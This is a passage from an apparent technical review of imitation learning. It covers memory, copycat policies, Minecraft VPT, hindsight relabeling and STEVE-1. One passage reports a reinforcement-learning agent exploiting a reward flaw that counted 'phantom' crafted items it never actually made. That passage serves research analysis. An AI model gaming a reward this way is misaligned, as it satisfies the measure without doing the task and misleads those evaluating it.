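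Robot experiments confirm that longer memories can help. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, trained policies with between 2 and 16 steps of history. On a simple task with a peg, going beyond four steps helped little. Longer histories helped a lot on harder tasks, such as moving a block to the center of the view and then back to where it started.

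These results concern goal switching only indirectly, because returning the block mostly requires remembering a fact. In several of the other simulated tasks, the demonstrations contain different strategies and the policy has to settle on one. On some of those tasks, policies that saw only the current and previous frames did fairly well. A policy therefore does not always need memory to stay with a strategy, perhaps because its position often shows which strategy it has begun.

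A policy can also come to depend on memory it could have done without. *WorldToken* (2026) reports on 50 robot policies trained with ten steps of history. Cutting the history to one or two steps during testing lowered the success rate of every policy. With a single step, they succeeded 28 percent of the time on average, compared with 47 percent for policies trained with a single step. Shortening a policy's memory after training, for example to save computing time, may lower its success rate more than training it with a short memory would.

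### Copying the last action

People's actions usually change slowly, so a policy that imitates them can predict most actions by repeating the previous one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* and illustrate it with a car at a red light. The driver brakes for many frames, then accelerates for many frames after the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every frame correctly except the one where the driver sets off. Its loss is very low, but when it controls the car, the car never leaves the light.

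Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the copycat problem, because people's actions change slowly there too. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) points out that training and validation loss are both low in such cases and that this is not overfitting. Hiding past actions from the policy doesn't help much. According to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), policies commonly learn to recover those actions from the sequence of observations. That paper also lists "inertia" and "causal confusion" as other names for the problem.

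Wen and colleagues tested clones with a history of two observations on six simulated bodies, such as a walker and a humanoid, with velocities hidden. They measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. The clones' actions were more predictable than the experts' on all six bodies, and for the humanoid the prediction error was almost 40 times smaller. Some clones controlling a simulated running animal never started to move.

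Policies given history still did better than those given a single observation in five of the six tasks. On the walker task, the cloned policy scored 363 with one observation and 592 with two, while the expert scored 2,428. Wen and colleagues then trained the network to discard information about the previous action unless it helped predict the next one. This raised the walker score to 1,296.

A test in the corridor cannot distinguish a policy that keeps its goal from one that merely repeats its last step, because repeating the last step completes every crossing. A route with a turn can distinguish them. A driver who wants the second road on the left goes straight at the first junction and turns at the second, but a policy that repeats its last step goes straight at both.

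More recent policies may have the opposite problem. Torne and colleagues made a similar measurement on three simulated robot tasks. Policies trained by regression depended on their previous action more than the demonstrators did, but diffusion policies depended on theirs about 10 to 100 times less than the demonstrators did. Repeated switching between strategies would produce this weak dependence, but so would small random variations in each movement.

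One remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones. During use, the policy can also generate several candidates, each with a reconstructed past and a planned future, and carry out the one whose past best matches what the robot did. This favors plans that fit the robot's behavior so far. Increasing the number of candidates from one to five raised success on three difficult simulated tasks by about 5 percent. On four tasks with real robots, policies trained to reconstruct their past succeeded 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 15 percent for policies without a history. Policies that had the history but not this training almost always failed on three of the four tasks.

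### Histories unlike any in the data

Computing the ideal policy requires knowing what people did after every history it may encounter. Even with only two possible actions per step, there are 65,536 sequences of 16 actions, and most never occur in the data. *Workspace Models* (2026) concludes that robot data are usually too scarce for a policy to use its full history directly.

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, argue that this lack of coverage is the main obstacle. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot enters a seven-digit code and has to remember how many buttons it has pressed. They trained the network to report that number, which should have helped if the only problem was that the network ignored its history. The reports became more accurate on new demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent, and the success rate fell from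 56 to 19 percent. The network had apparently learned to count from details that appear in skilled demonstrations but not in a robot's clumsier attempts.

Their own method keeps only a few important moments from the past. A separate vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, checks the camera once per second for events such as a drawer opening. The policy then receives the current image and the images of those events. Two attempts that differ in many small ways can therefore produce almost the same input. They compared four kinds of policy on real robots:

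| Task | Current image only | Full history | Past-token prediction | Key moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Serve two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Replace a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Take apart and rebuild a stack | 7% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14% | 13% | 32% | 54% |

Policies that saw only the current image opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly, or moved a puzzle piece back and forth. The robot had a single task throughout and repeated itself because it had lost track of its progress, though the loops looked like indecision. Some policies with a full history instead went through the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. They kept to a sequence of movements that no longer served the goal.

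Past-token prediction did much worse here than in the tests by Torne and colleagues, although two of the tasks were similarly difficult. Sobol Mark and colleagues used their own version of the method, and their demonstrations came from several people with different strategies. They also suggest that reconstructing past movements helps only if those movements show how far the task has progressed. A robot pulls its arm away from a drawer in much the same way whether it found the drawer empty or failed to grasp the key.

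More data can eventually make up for a poor choice of history. On the mug task, more demonstrations at first made the full-history policy worse, probably because they introduced more varied behavior, but with enough of them it matched the policy that received only key moments.

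## What do models trained on mixed human gameplay do when no goal is given?

Minecraft has no set objective, and its players do very different things in the same landscape. In 2022, OpenAI trained a policy on about 70,000 hours of their play, with no record of what each player was trying to do. The policy was a behavior prior, meaning it was cloned from varied human behavior as a starting point for later training. Before that later training, it did a little of almost everything and crafted far less than people do. Goal switching could explain the published numbers, but so could several other things.

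### Learning actions from video

Online videos show the screen but not the keys the player pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) inferred the keys with an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts which action took place between video frames. They trained it on 1,962 hours of play by paid contractors, recorded with their keypresses and mouse movements. The network takes 128 frames as input, including frames from after the action. If the view swings left in the next frame, the player moved the mouse left, and this can be identified without working out why the player did it. On recordings not used in training, the network got 90.6 percent of keypresses right.

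The researchers then searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. They removed segments from other game modes and segments with overlays such as channel logos, which left the 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labeled every frame with an action, and a second network with 0.5 billion parameters learned by ordinary behavior cloning to predict those labels from the current and earlier frames. This is much harder than labeling, because the clone does not receive later frames and has to predict what a player will choose to do. On the same recordings, the labeling network needed about a hundredth as much data as a clone.

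The clone's memory spans 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds at the game's 20 frames per second. A proficient player takes about 50 seconds to make a crafting table, so the clone cannot remember most of that task. It can still see some of its progress on the screen, which shows the items within easy reach. The design also lets some information from earlier frames survive, but apparently not much. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) inserted one odd frame into the input of a later version of the model. Once that frame had left the 6.4-second window, it changed the action probabilities by only around 0.1 percent.

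A model can even mix conflicting behaviors within a single action. Baker and colleagues imagine a state in which half the players move forward while attacking, and the other half move left while dropping an item. A network that decides on each key independently would press each of these four keys with probability one half. All 16 combinations would then be equally likely, though players used only 2 of them. Baker and colleagues therefore had their network choose among whole combinations of keys, but this made little difference to what it achieved in the game.

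### Behavior without a goal

Baker and colleagues ran the clone in 2,500 one-hour games, each in a new world with no items. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, or about one every five hours, while the contractors made 5.44. A player needs a crafting table for most of the game's later tools. The clone also chopped trees, picked flowers and made dye from them, hunted animals, killed zombies, ate berries and mushrooms, and took items from village chests. It swam, and it built pillars under itself by jumping and placing blocks.

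Average counts, such as tables made per hour, are poor evidence of whether a policy switches goals, for example by gathering wood for a table and then dropping the project when a flower comes into view. In the corridor example, a perfect memoryless clone abandoned most of its crossings but still took every action in every cell as often as the demonstrators did. If the same conditions held in Minecraft, a perfect clone would make as many tables per hour as the people in the videos, however often it switched goals.

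The conditions don't quite hold, because the screen usually hides part of the player's inventory and the clone always started in a new world, whereas many of the videos presumably did not. Goal switching could therefore lower the count. Even so, a 29-fold gap suggests that the clone also fitted the data poorly in these situations, or that the people in the videos it learned from played differently from the contractors, whose play the 5.44 figure describes.

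### What narrower data changed

Baker and colleagues trained the clone further on two smaller collections with a narrower range of activities. The rows with a multiplier compare the result with the original clone.

| | Early-game videos | House-building recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of play | About 3,000 hours | About 420 hours |
| Players | People in online videos | Contractors told to build a basic house in 10 minutes |
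| Action labels | Inferred | Recorded |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times as many | 213 times as many |
| Planks | 6.1 times as many | 59 times as many |
| Logs | 4.3 times as many | 7 times as many |
| New skills | None | Wooden and stone tools |

The 213-fold increase is weaker evidence than it seems that the original clone could already make tables and lacked only a steady purpose, because the house-building recordings differed from the videos in several ways at once. They had a single purpose, their action labels were exact, and they came from the same version of the game that Baker and colleagues used for testing. The early-game videos are a cleaner comparison, because they were already part of the original training data and had the same kind of labels. Concentrating on them produced a much smaller gain, but they still contained a variety of goals, since people do different things in their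 first five minutes too.

Multiplying 0.19 by 213 gives about 40 tables an hour, seven times the contractors' rate in ordinary play. Such a high rate is odd because a player can reuse the same table. The fine-tuned clone may have been repeating an early step of the house-building recordings because its memory no longer contained the last table it had made. If so, the higher count reflects a narrower range of behavior more than better progress toward a house.

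Two other results suggest that the clone had learned more than its behavior without a goal showed. Its performance without a goal stopped improving about a third of the way through training on the videos. But when Baker and colleagues fine-tuned successive versions on recordings of house-building, the later versions kept doing better. Training on those recordings alone worked much worse.

Without a goal, a version with 71 million parameters did better than the one with 0.5 billion and even made a few wooden tools. After fine-tuning on house-building, the larger model did better. All versions had learned from the same mixture of players, so the mixture alone doesn't explain why the largest did worst without a goal. Baker and colleagues suspect that the largest model had learned visual quirks of online video that the test game lacked, and that fine-tuning quickly corrected this.

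### What rewards added

Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to give the model one objective, obtaining a diamond pickaxe. They rewarded it for each item along the way, over about 1.3 million ten-minute games. They used a smaller version of the model to save computing time and compared three starting points.

An agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. An agent that started from the broad clone reached a reward of about 13 and got as far as furnaces and iron ore. Starting from the clone fine-tuned on early-game videos, the agent reached a reward of 25. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 percent of games, found diamonds in almost 20 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Human players with the same objective did so in 57, 15 and 12 percent of games, respectively.

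Training also penalized the agent for departing from the action probabilities of the clone it started from, and this penalty weakened as training went on. Without the penalty, the agent that started from early-game play never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think it lost the skills needed for later items before it could use them. A broad behavior prior can thus help later training even if it achieves little without a goal.

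The advantage of the early-game start may have come mainly from a flaw in the reward rather than from the broad clone's scattered goals. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behavior, describes the flaw. If a player clicks on a recipe and closes the inventory too quickly, the item appears there although the player has not made it and cannot use it. The reward counted these phantom items, and the researchers came to think this was the main reason the agent that started from the broad clone stalled. The agent that started from early-game play did not get stuck this way, perhaps because it had a stronger tendency to craft properly.

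Dharna and colleagues say the stalled agent failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe, but the 2022 paper reports that it obtained furnaces and iron ore. Phantom items might explain the furnaces but not the iron ore, which a player has to mine with a real stone pickaxe. Either way, a flaw in the reward could have caused much of the gap between the two agents, so it is weak evidence about goal switching.

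### Telling the explanations apart

The low crafting rate could come from scattered goals, weak skill, poor play in the videos, mislabeled actions, or a combination. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

If the model lacks skill, it should also fail when it starts with the materials in hand. Jucys and colleagues ran this test on the model trained to get a diamond pickaxe, starting it with enough logs for a crafting table. It appeared to abandon its goal on the first attempt, when it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to chop trees. It took more than 500 further attempts for this to happen again, and in most of the others the model used the logs and went on with the task. The same test on the original clone would show whether it struggles with crafting or with getting to that stage.

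A clone can also make few tables because it stands still. People press nothing in about 35 percent of frames, but early versions of the clone often pressed nothing in 95 percent. When Baker and colleagues removed the idle frames from the training data, the crafting rates rose. The car in Wen and colleagues' work that never leaves a red light has a similar problem, and neither case involves a conflict between goals.

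Counting how many tables the video players themselves made, starting from the same situations, would show whether they were simply worse. A comparison with the contractors cannot show this.

Mislabeled actions seem less likely to be the main cause. Baker and colleagues trained labeling models on different amounts of contractor play, used each to label the early-game videos, and trained a new clone on each set of labels. Clones began to make crafting tables once the labeling model had been trained on at least 50 hours of play, and training it on more than about 100 hours did not improve them further. The main results used labels from a model trained on 1,962 hours, so better labels of the same kind would probably have helped little, although this test cannot detect errors that all the labeling models share.

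A controlled experiment could hold most of these factors fixed. The same contractors would record their exact keypresses on several tasks. One clone would train on the recordings of a single task, and another on those recordings plus all the others. If only the second clone dropped the task halfway, the mixture of goals would be the likely cause.

### Counting switches

Item counts don't show what a policy was doing before it failed to make an item. To count goal switches, one can save the game at a branch point and run the policy from there many times. *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of learning goals from Minecraft videos, describes a suitable scene in which players with an axe stand in front of a tree, and some chop it while others walk past to explore.

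In an invented example, people and two clones each make 100 runs. In each group, 60 runs start chopping a tree and 40 walk past it. To detect goal switching, we need to know how many of those 60 runs finish the tree, and why the others don't. The split alone is not goal switching, because people split this way too, and each run may still keep to whatever it started.

| What happens next | People | Clone A | Clone B |
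|---|---|---|---|
| Finish chopping the tree | 54 | 24 | 24 |
| Still chopping when time runs out | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Leave because a zombie attacks | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Leave for no visible reason | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Both clones finish 40 percent of the trees they start on, compared with 90 percent for people. Clone A leaves for no visible reason in half of its runs, compared with 5 percent for people, so its excess switching is 45 percentage points. Clone B leaves exactly as often as people do, and its lower completion rate comes only from chopping badly. A test that reported only completed trees would rate the two clones equally.

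The people's own rate of unexplained departures has to be subtracted from the clone's first, because a good clone reproduces some departures whose reasons the recording omits. Detecting a small difference also takes many runs. A clone that left without a recorded reason 6 times in 60 could easily have the same underlying rate as people who did so 3 times in 60. Jucys and colleagues report that one run of their Minecraft agent takes about 15 minutes of processor time, so 1,000 runs would take 250 hours.

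In free play, nobody marks the branch points, so researchers have to infer the goal from the trajectory. Cai and colleagues trained a network that maps video clips to points in a learned space of goals, where clips of similar activities tend to lie close together. A second network estimates the goal from past frames alone. They built these networks to steer an agent with example videos, but researchers could also apply them to a clone's play every few seconds and count lasting changes in the inferred goal. Seo and Unhelkar's model of changing intentions might also work for this.

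A count of goal switches is very sensitive to labeling mistakes. Suppose a five-minute run is divided into 30 ten-second pieces, and the goal-inference model mislabels 5 percent of them, or 1.5 per run. Each isolated mistake looks like two switches, one away from the true goal and one back, so a policy that never changes goals would appear to switch about three times. Counting only changes that last for several pieces would reduce this error, but it would also miss real switches that were brief.

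Some mistakes are also systematic. Cai and colleagues found that videos of different activities partly overlapped in their space, possibly because chopping trees and harvesting crops both involve repeated attacks. The policy can also misperceive the scene. Jucys and colleagues placed a stationary villager in brown clothes under tree leaves, and the agent punched it to death in roughly 30 percent of games, apparently because it mistook the villager for a tree trunk. A goal-inference model might record a switch from woodcutting to fighting, although the agent was still trying to collect wood.

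It would therefore make sense to test the method first on people whose goals are known. Baker and colleagues have suitable recordings, because they assigned some contractors specific tasks, such as collecting wood or building a house. Applying the same goal-inference model to the clone and to the people in its training data would also give the human baseline, and at least some of the model's errors would affect both sets of results.

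### A long task with a short memory

Jucys and colleagues studied the internals of the version trained to obtain a diamond pickaxe. Their findings suggest how a policy with a memory of 6.4 seconds can keep to a task that takes 3 to 10 minutes. They don't show how the original clone behaved in free play, because the version they studied had a single rewarded objective.

The network has 64 attention heads, which draw information from particular frames in its memory. Together they gave most weight to the last three or four frames and to a few older ones. The older frames often showed signs of progress, such as a block that had just broken or a message about a new stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suggest that the network uses the recent frames to track its current action and the older ones to track which part of the task it has reached, though they call this speculative. When they cleared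 the memory at every step, the agent barely managed to chop one log and never crafted anything. This test may exaggerate how much memory matters, because the network, like the robot policies in *WorldToken*, had always trained with a history.

The choice of what to do next was easier to disturb than an action already under way. When Jucys and colleagues filled the whole memory with red frames, the probability of attacking the tree in front of the agent returned to almost 100 percent within a few frames, but the probabilities for turning the camera took much longer to recover. Switching off single attention-head outputs made a difference only when the agent was already uncertain about its action. If the original clone works in the same way, small disturbances should change its goal mainly when it is choosing what to do next.

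They also ran something close to the branch-point test. The agent faced two villagers under leaves, equally far away to the left and right. In roughly 100 runs, about half went to each side. Several ran past both villagers toward trees farther off, and one turned round and left. As in the tree example, this split shows that identical starts lead to different choices, but the agent could still have committed fully to one choice within each run.

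### Later models trained on game video

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) extended cloning from video to more than 1,000 games. They avoided most of the labeling problem by collecting videos in which the player showed a live picture of the controller on screen. A network read the buttons from this picture with 96 percent accuracy. They kept the stretches in which players pressed something at least half the time, about 40,000 hours in total. The policy they trained receives only the current frame, with no goal or instructions, and produces the next 16 actions. Adding earlier frames did not improve it.

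Magne and colleagues tested the policy on 30 tasks in 10 games, with five runs per task, and measured how many it completed but not how often it dropped one goal for another. They chose tasks in which the opening image makes clear what to do, such as a boss fight, and they think this may be why a longer history didn't help. A memoryless policy is least likely to switch goals in such scenes, because nearly all the players in the data want the same thing there. A good completion rate on these tasks therefore doesn't show how the policy would behave in an open landscape with several attractive options.

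*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, is a model that follows instructions and can write out its reasoning before it acts. Some of its training data came from players who spoke their thoughts aloud at least three times a minute, so the recordings include some of the players' thinking, which silent videos leave out. The team reports about twice the success rate of the previous best model on open-world Minecraft tasks. As with clones A and B, a success rate alone doesn't show whether a model dropped an instruction or kept trying and failed.

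The team also found that more than 90 percent of recorded actions repeated the previous one. To keep these from dominating the training, they halved the weight of each further repetition, so that a key held for ten steps counts about as much as two separate actions. This discourages the model from copying its last action, but it also means that a model that fit the weighted data perfectly would repeat actions less often than the players do. Suppose that players who have held a key for five steps keep holding it 90 percent of the time. The next repetition has a weight of 1/32, so a model that minimized the weighted loss would continue only 22 percent of the time. Later stages of training may correct this, and releasing a key does not necessarily mean dropping a goal. Still, counting how often the actions change would be a misleading way to measure goal switching in such a model. The players'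 spoken comments would be a better guide, because they can show when a person changed plans and sometimes why.

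## Does telling the policy its goal keep it on course?

A goal-conditioned policy takes a description of the desired outcome as an extra input, so it doesn't have to infer the goal from the scene. In the corridor example, where half the demonstrators walk each way, the extra input eliminates goal switching. Everyone heading for cell 10 walks right, so a clone given cell 10 as its goal also walks right in every cell. It completes every crossing without memory because the goal stays in the input for the whole run.

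Whether telling a policy its goal keeps it on course depends a lot on where the goals in the training data come from. Most recordings aren't labeled with what the person was trying to do, so researchers often assume that people intended whatever they ended up doing. This works well for short tasks, but it also teaches the policy people's detours and lucky guesses. In some policies, the goal also has little effect on the actions they take.

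### Treating outcomes as goals

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), is the probability of taking action a in state s given goal g. If each recording were labeled with the person's true goal, the clone with the lowest loss would copy the people who pursued g, so π(a | s, g) would equal π_g(a | s). The shares P(g | s), which made the ordinary clone redraw its goal at every step, would no longer affect the choice of action.

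Hindsight relabeling supplies goals when nobody wrote them down. It treats an outcome that a recording reached as if it had been the goal from the start. Training repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random window from a recording, such as steps 40 to 90.
2. Take the last state in the window as the goal.
3. Train the policy to predict each action in the window from the state at that step and the goal.

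The loss is the behavior cloning loss with the goal added as an input to the policy, L = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ, gᵢ). One can pair each action with every later state as its goal, so a recording with 100 actions gives 5,050 training pairs of an action and a goal.

Ding, Phielipp and colleagues tried this in *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019), using a simulated point that moves through four rooms joined by narrow openings. They had 20 demonstrations, each with a known goal. A clone trained only on those goals failed to reach many of the places the demonstrators had passed on the way. Adding those places as goals improved the clone in this task and in three others.

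Their argument for relabeling is that a demonstrator who wanted to reach one of those places would have taken the same actions. This holds only if the demonstrations follow the fastest route between any two points along them. To test demonstrations that don't, Ding and colleagues added noise to the experts' actions and, in the four rooms, replaced 40 percent of them with random ones. Adding a cloning loss to reinforcement learning then barely improved on reinforcement learning without demonstrations. An alternative that rewarded the agent for moving the way the experts did, without requiring it to copy each action exactly, performed much better.

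An agent can also relabel its own behavior. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) use no expert. The agent tries to reach a goal, often ends up somewhere else, and then trains on that attempt as a demonstration of how to reach the place where it ended up. With repetition, it gets better at reaching the goals it is given.

### What a relabeled policy copies

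Let π_D(a | s) be the ordinary clone's probability of action a, and let P(g | s, a) be the share of people who reached g after taking a in state s. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained relabeled policy is

π(a | s, g) ∝ π_D(a | s) · P(g | s, a).

The first factor is the crowd's habit. The second is how often the action led to the goal, given everything those people did afterwards.

In the corridor, relabeling each run with the cell where it ended separates people who cross on purpose from aimless walkers who flip a coin at every step, which ordinary memoryless cloning can't do. Among the purposeful walkers, everyone who reached cell 10 walked right at every step, so a policy trained on the relabeled runs gets from cell 1 to cell 10 in nine steps.

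Among the aimless walkers in cell 5, 60 percent of those who step right end up in cell 10, compared with 40 percent of those who step left. The relabeled policy therefore steps right from cell 5 with probability 0.6. It still reaches cell 10 every time, because it never steps into cell 0, a step that no walker who reached cell 10 took. But it takes 33 steps on average. A second round of relabeling wouldn't shorten the walk, since all runs now reach cell 10 and relabeling doesn't favor the shorter ones. Including the number of remaining steps in the goal would help, because only a straight walk covers nine cells in nine steps.

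### When habit outweighs the instruction

Many people who upload Minecraft videos talk while they play, and sometimes they say what they are about to do. Baker and colleagues used this commentary to train a version of Video PreTraining that accepts text. They cut the captioned videos in their dataset, about 17,000 hours, into 30-second pieces and gave the model the words spoken in and around each piece as it learned to predict the player's actions.

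The researchers then gave the model sentences such as "I'm going to collect seeds" and ran 1,000 five-minute games for each. The model collected more seeds, wood or dirt when the sentence mentioned them, and it traveled farther when told to explore or find water. But it did not reliably gather flowers or hunt animals, and they saw no sign that it made more progress on a house when told to build one.

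In another test, the model started at a crafting window with various materials and an instruction naming the item to make. The instruction had no clear effect. Most players with enough material for a stone pickaxe would make one, and the model often did too, even when told to make a wooden one.

The formula shows how this can happen even when training succeeds. Suppose 95 percent of players with these materials make the stone pickaxe and the rest make the wooden one. Suppose also that those who make the wooden one are twice as likely as the others to have talked about a wooden pickaxe in the surrounding half minute. A perfect clone given a sentence about a wooden pickaxe would still make one only about 10 percent of the time. Commentary is weak evidence of what a player is doing at a given moment, because people also talk about what they did earlier or plan to do later.

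The driving planners that Wu and colleagues tested in 2025 probably ignored turn commands partly for the same reason, since the scene alone usually predicted what the recorded driver did.

### STEVE-1

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) turned Video PreTraining into a model that follows short instructions, for about $60 of additional computing. It started from a version already improved by reinforcement learning and used hindsight relabeling instead of captions.

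A goal in STEVE-1 is a list of 512 numbers that summarizes 16 frames of video, a little under a second. The numbers come from MineCLIP, an existing network trained to match Minecraft clips with the words that accompany them, so clips of similar events get similar numbers. The policy adds a transformed version of the goal to its features for each frame before predicting the next action. For written instructions, another, smaller network converts the text into the numbers that a matching clip would have. Training this network took only 2,000 hand-labeled clips, plus others matched with text automatically.

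Lifshitz and colleagues trained on 54 million frames, about a month of play, using a method they call packed hindsight relabeling. They take a 640-step segment (32 seconds) and jump ahead a random 15 to 200 steps. The clip at that point becomes the goal for the steps leading up to it. They repeat this through the rest of the segment, which gives about six goals in a row.

Changing goals within a training sequence probably matters for a policy with memory. If every sequence had only one goal, the policy could infer much of that goal from its own recent actions and rely less on the goal input. It might then continue an old task after receiving a new instruction. Packed relabeling gives it many examples in which the goal changes while the history stays the same.

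The team also deliberately included abrupt changes of behavior. More than a quarter of the frames came from earlier Minecraft models playing on their own. At each step there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that another model would take over and a 1 in 750 chance that the agent would turn to face a new direction. With goal labels, a clone can learn from such data to switch when the instruction changes, as a user wants, instead of learning to switch at random.

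Lifshitz and colleagues tested STEVE-1 on 11 single-step tasks, such as chopping a tree or digging a hole, and two multi-step ones. They report that it reliably completes 12 of the 13. In games of two and a half minutes, with the best wording for each instruction, it collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as a Video PreTraining model given no goal.

One measure used to evaluate STEVE-1 compares the goal with the most similar moment in the run, so an agent that digs briefly and then wanders off can still score well. The number of items collected is better evidence of persistence. When its instruction was about something else, STEVE-1 also collected less of an item than the model without a goal. This suggests the goal held back competing activities, although there were only ten runs per instruction.

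### Turning up the goal

Even after this training, STEVE-1 often ignored its instruction and did what players usually do. Lifshitz and colleagues reduced the problem with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. During training, they removed the goal 10 percent of the time, so the same network also learned to act without one. At each step of a game, they compute the network's scores for every action twice, with and without the goal, and combine them:

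guided score = (1 + λ) · score with goal − λ · score without goal.

The network turns these scores into probabilities. At λ = 0, guidance has no effect. A larger λ favors actions that the goal makes more likely, even if they remain unlikely. Suppose the policy can either chop a tree or walk on, and it chops with probability 0.3 when told to collect wood and 0.1 without a goal. With guidance, it chops 62 percent of the time at λ = 1 and 99.7 percent at λ = 5.

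STEVE-1 did best with a guidance strength λ between about 5 and 7. At those values, it collected 7.5 times as much dirt, 15 times as much wood and 23 times as many seeds as it did without guidance. Much of its advantage over earlier models therefore comes from this one change to how it picks actions.

Beyond that range, results got worse. One likely reason is that the formula also magnifies errors in the two estimates. For example, the network might give an action a probability of 0.2 percent with the goal and 0.05 percent without it. At λ = 5, that action becomes almost seven times as likely as one with a probability of 30 percent in both cases, even if the difference between 0.2 and 0.05 percent is only noise.

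### Habit, luck and other people's plans

Suppose people can try to reach a prize through a risky door, which works 10 percent of the time, or by a path that always works. Out of 1,000 people, 900 take the door and 100 take the path. The prize is reached by 90 of the people who take the door and all 100 who take the path.

Hindsight relabeling trains the policy for "reach the prize" on these 190 people, so the policy takes the path 53 percent of the time and the door 47 percent. It succeeds 57 percent of the time, which is much better than the crowd's 19 percent, but an agent that always took the path would always succeed. The 90 people who got lucky with the door look exactly like people who knew what they were doing, and there are many of them because so many people chose the door.

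Guidance helps here. Inserting the formula for a relabeled policy into the guidance formula gives

π(a | s, g) ∝ π_D(a | s) · P(g | s, a)^(1 + λ).

The habit counts once and the success rate counts 1 + λ times, so the policy takes the path 92 percent of the time when λ = 1 and almost always when λ = 5.

But the recorded success rate also depends on what people wanted to do next. In a second example, half the people walk down a lane to a crossroads, where one road leads straight to the prize. Only 20 percent of them take that road, because the others are going somewhere else. The other half enter a lottery and win the prize 50 percent of the time. The lane is the better choice for anyone who wants the prize, but its recorded success rate is 20 percent, compared with 50 percent for the lottery.

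| Success in reaching the prize | Door or path | Lane or lottery |
|---|---|---|
| People in the recordings | 19% | 35% |
| Relabeled policy | 57% | 64% |
| With guidance, λ = 1 | 93% | 57% |
| With guidance, λ = 5 | almost 100% | 50% |
| Best possible | 100% | 100% |

If the relabeled policy enters the lane, it always takes the right road at the crossroads, because everyone who reached the prize from there took that road. But it enters the lane only 29 percent of the time, and guidance lowers that rate. The mixture of goals in the data makes the lane appear to be a worse route than it is. Such a policy can keep to its goal perfectly and still choose a poor route to it.

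Two papers propose ways to remove luck from the label. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) group recordings by what people did, so that the groups carry no information about how chance events turned out. They then label each recording with its group's average result. In the first example, everyone who took the door, including the winners, would get a label of 10 percent, and everyone who took the path would get 100 percent. A policy told to aim for 100 percent would always take the path. The method should also handle the second example if it puts people who took the prize road in their own group.

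They tested this on tasks including the number puzzle 2048 and Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random. The policy's scores came much closer to its target scores than they did with ordinary relabeling, and its best scores were higher.

In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) summarize the future of each recording in a hidden variable and penalize that variable for containing information about random events. They prove that, under their conditions, a policy trained this way gets, on average, the result it aims for. In very random environments, their method clearly did better than one that conditions on the raw result. But both papers use numerical scores as results. In recordings of free play, where the result is a whole scene, a method would first have to work out which parts of the scene were due to luck.

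### Outcomes that nobody intended

Every recording passes through many states that the person didn't care about. Suppose a player hits a tree a few times, loses interest and picks a flower. Relabeling marks the whole sequence as an example of how to pick a flower, so the policy learns the player's change of goal as part of the method. If 20 percent of the players who reached a flower had first hit a tree for no reason, the policy will do the same in 20 percent of its runs when told to pick a flower.

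Short windows reduce this problem because fewer of their actions are unrelated to the goal at the end. Lifshitz and colleagues tried windows of up to 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps, and 200 worked best. But 200 steps is only ten seconds, so STEVE-1 never trained on goals that take longer than that.

A clip can also leave out something important. Lifshitz and colleagues used some goal clips that showed a player hitting a block but not yet breaking it. The player presumably wanted to break the block, but STEVE-1 reproduced the clip and avoided breaking blocks. The team fixed this by choosing clips from slightly later in the recording. A goal can also be too loose. When given a video of someone punching a cow, STEVE-1 sometimes punched whichever animal was nearest.

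A complete state can also be too specific as a goal. Fournier, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *CLIC*, consider an agent that has to move one object, while the position of a second doesn't matter. If the goal is a full description of the scene, the agent has to put both objects in the stated positions, which is impossible if it can't control the second one. They attach a weight to each feature of the scene, so that the agent gets credit when the features that matter have the right values. The agent learns partly by watching another agent, Bob, whose intentions it can't observe. It uses only which objects Bob's actions changed, so Bob can demonstrate a skill without meaning to, as someone tidying a room shows how to pick up toys.

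More data wouldn't settle what someone intends. As Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning from Observation*, many different reward functions can explain the same optimal behavior. Someone who walks to the kitchen may want a drink, a snack, or just to leave the living room. The reason doesn't matter if the task is to reach the kitchen, but it does if the kitchen door is locked and the policy has to choose the next best thing.

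### Journeys that nobody recorded

Stitching, or joining pieces of different journeys, is hard for a relabeled policy because hindsight relabeling takes both the state and the goal from the same recording. If one person traveled from the airport to a taxi stand and another from there to a museum, no recording leads from the airport to the museum. For that journey, P(g | s, a) is zero for every action, so the formula is undefined. The network will still produce an action, but the loss doesn't train it to produce a good one.

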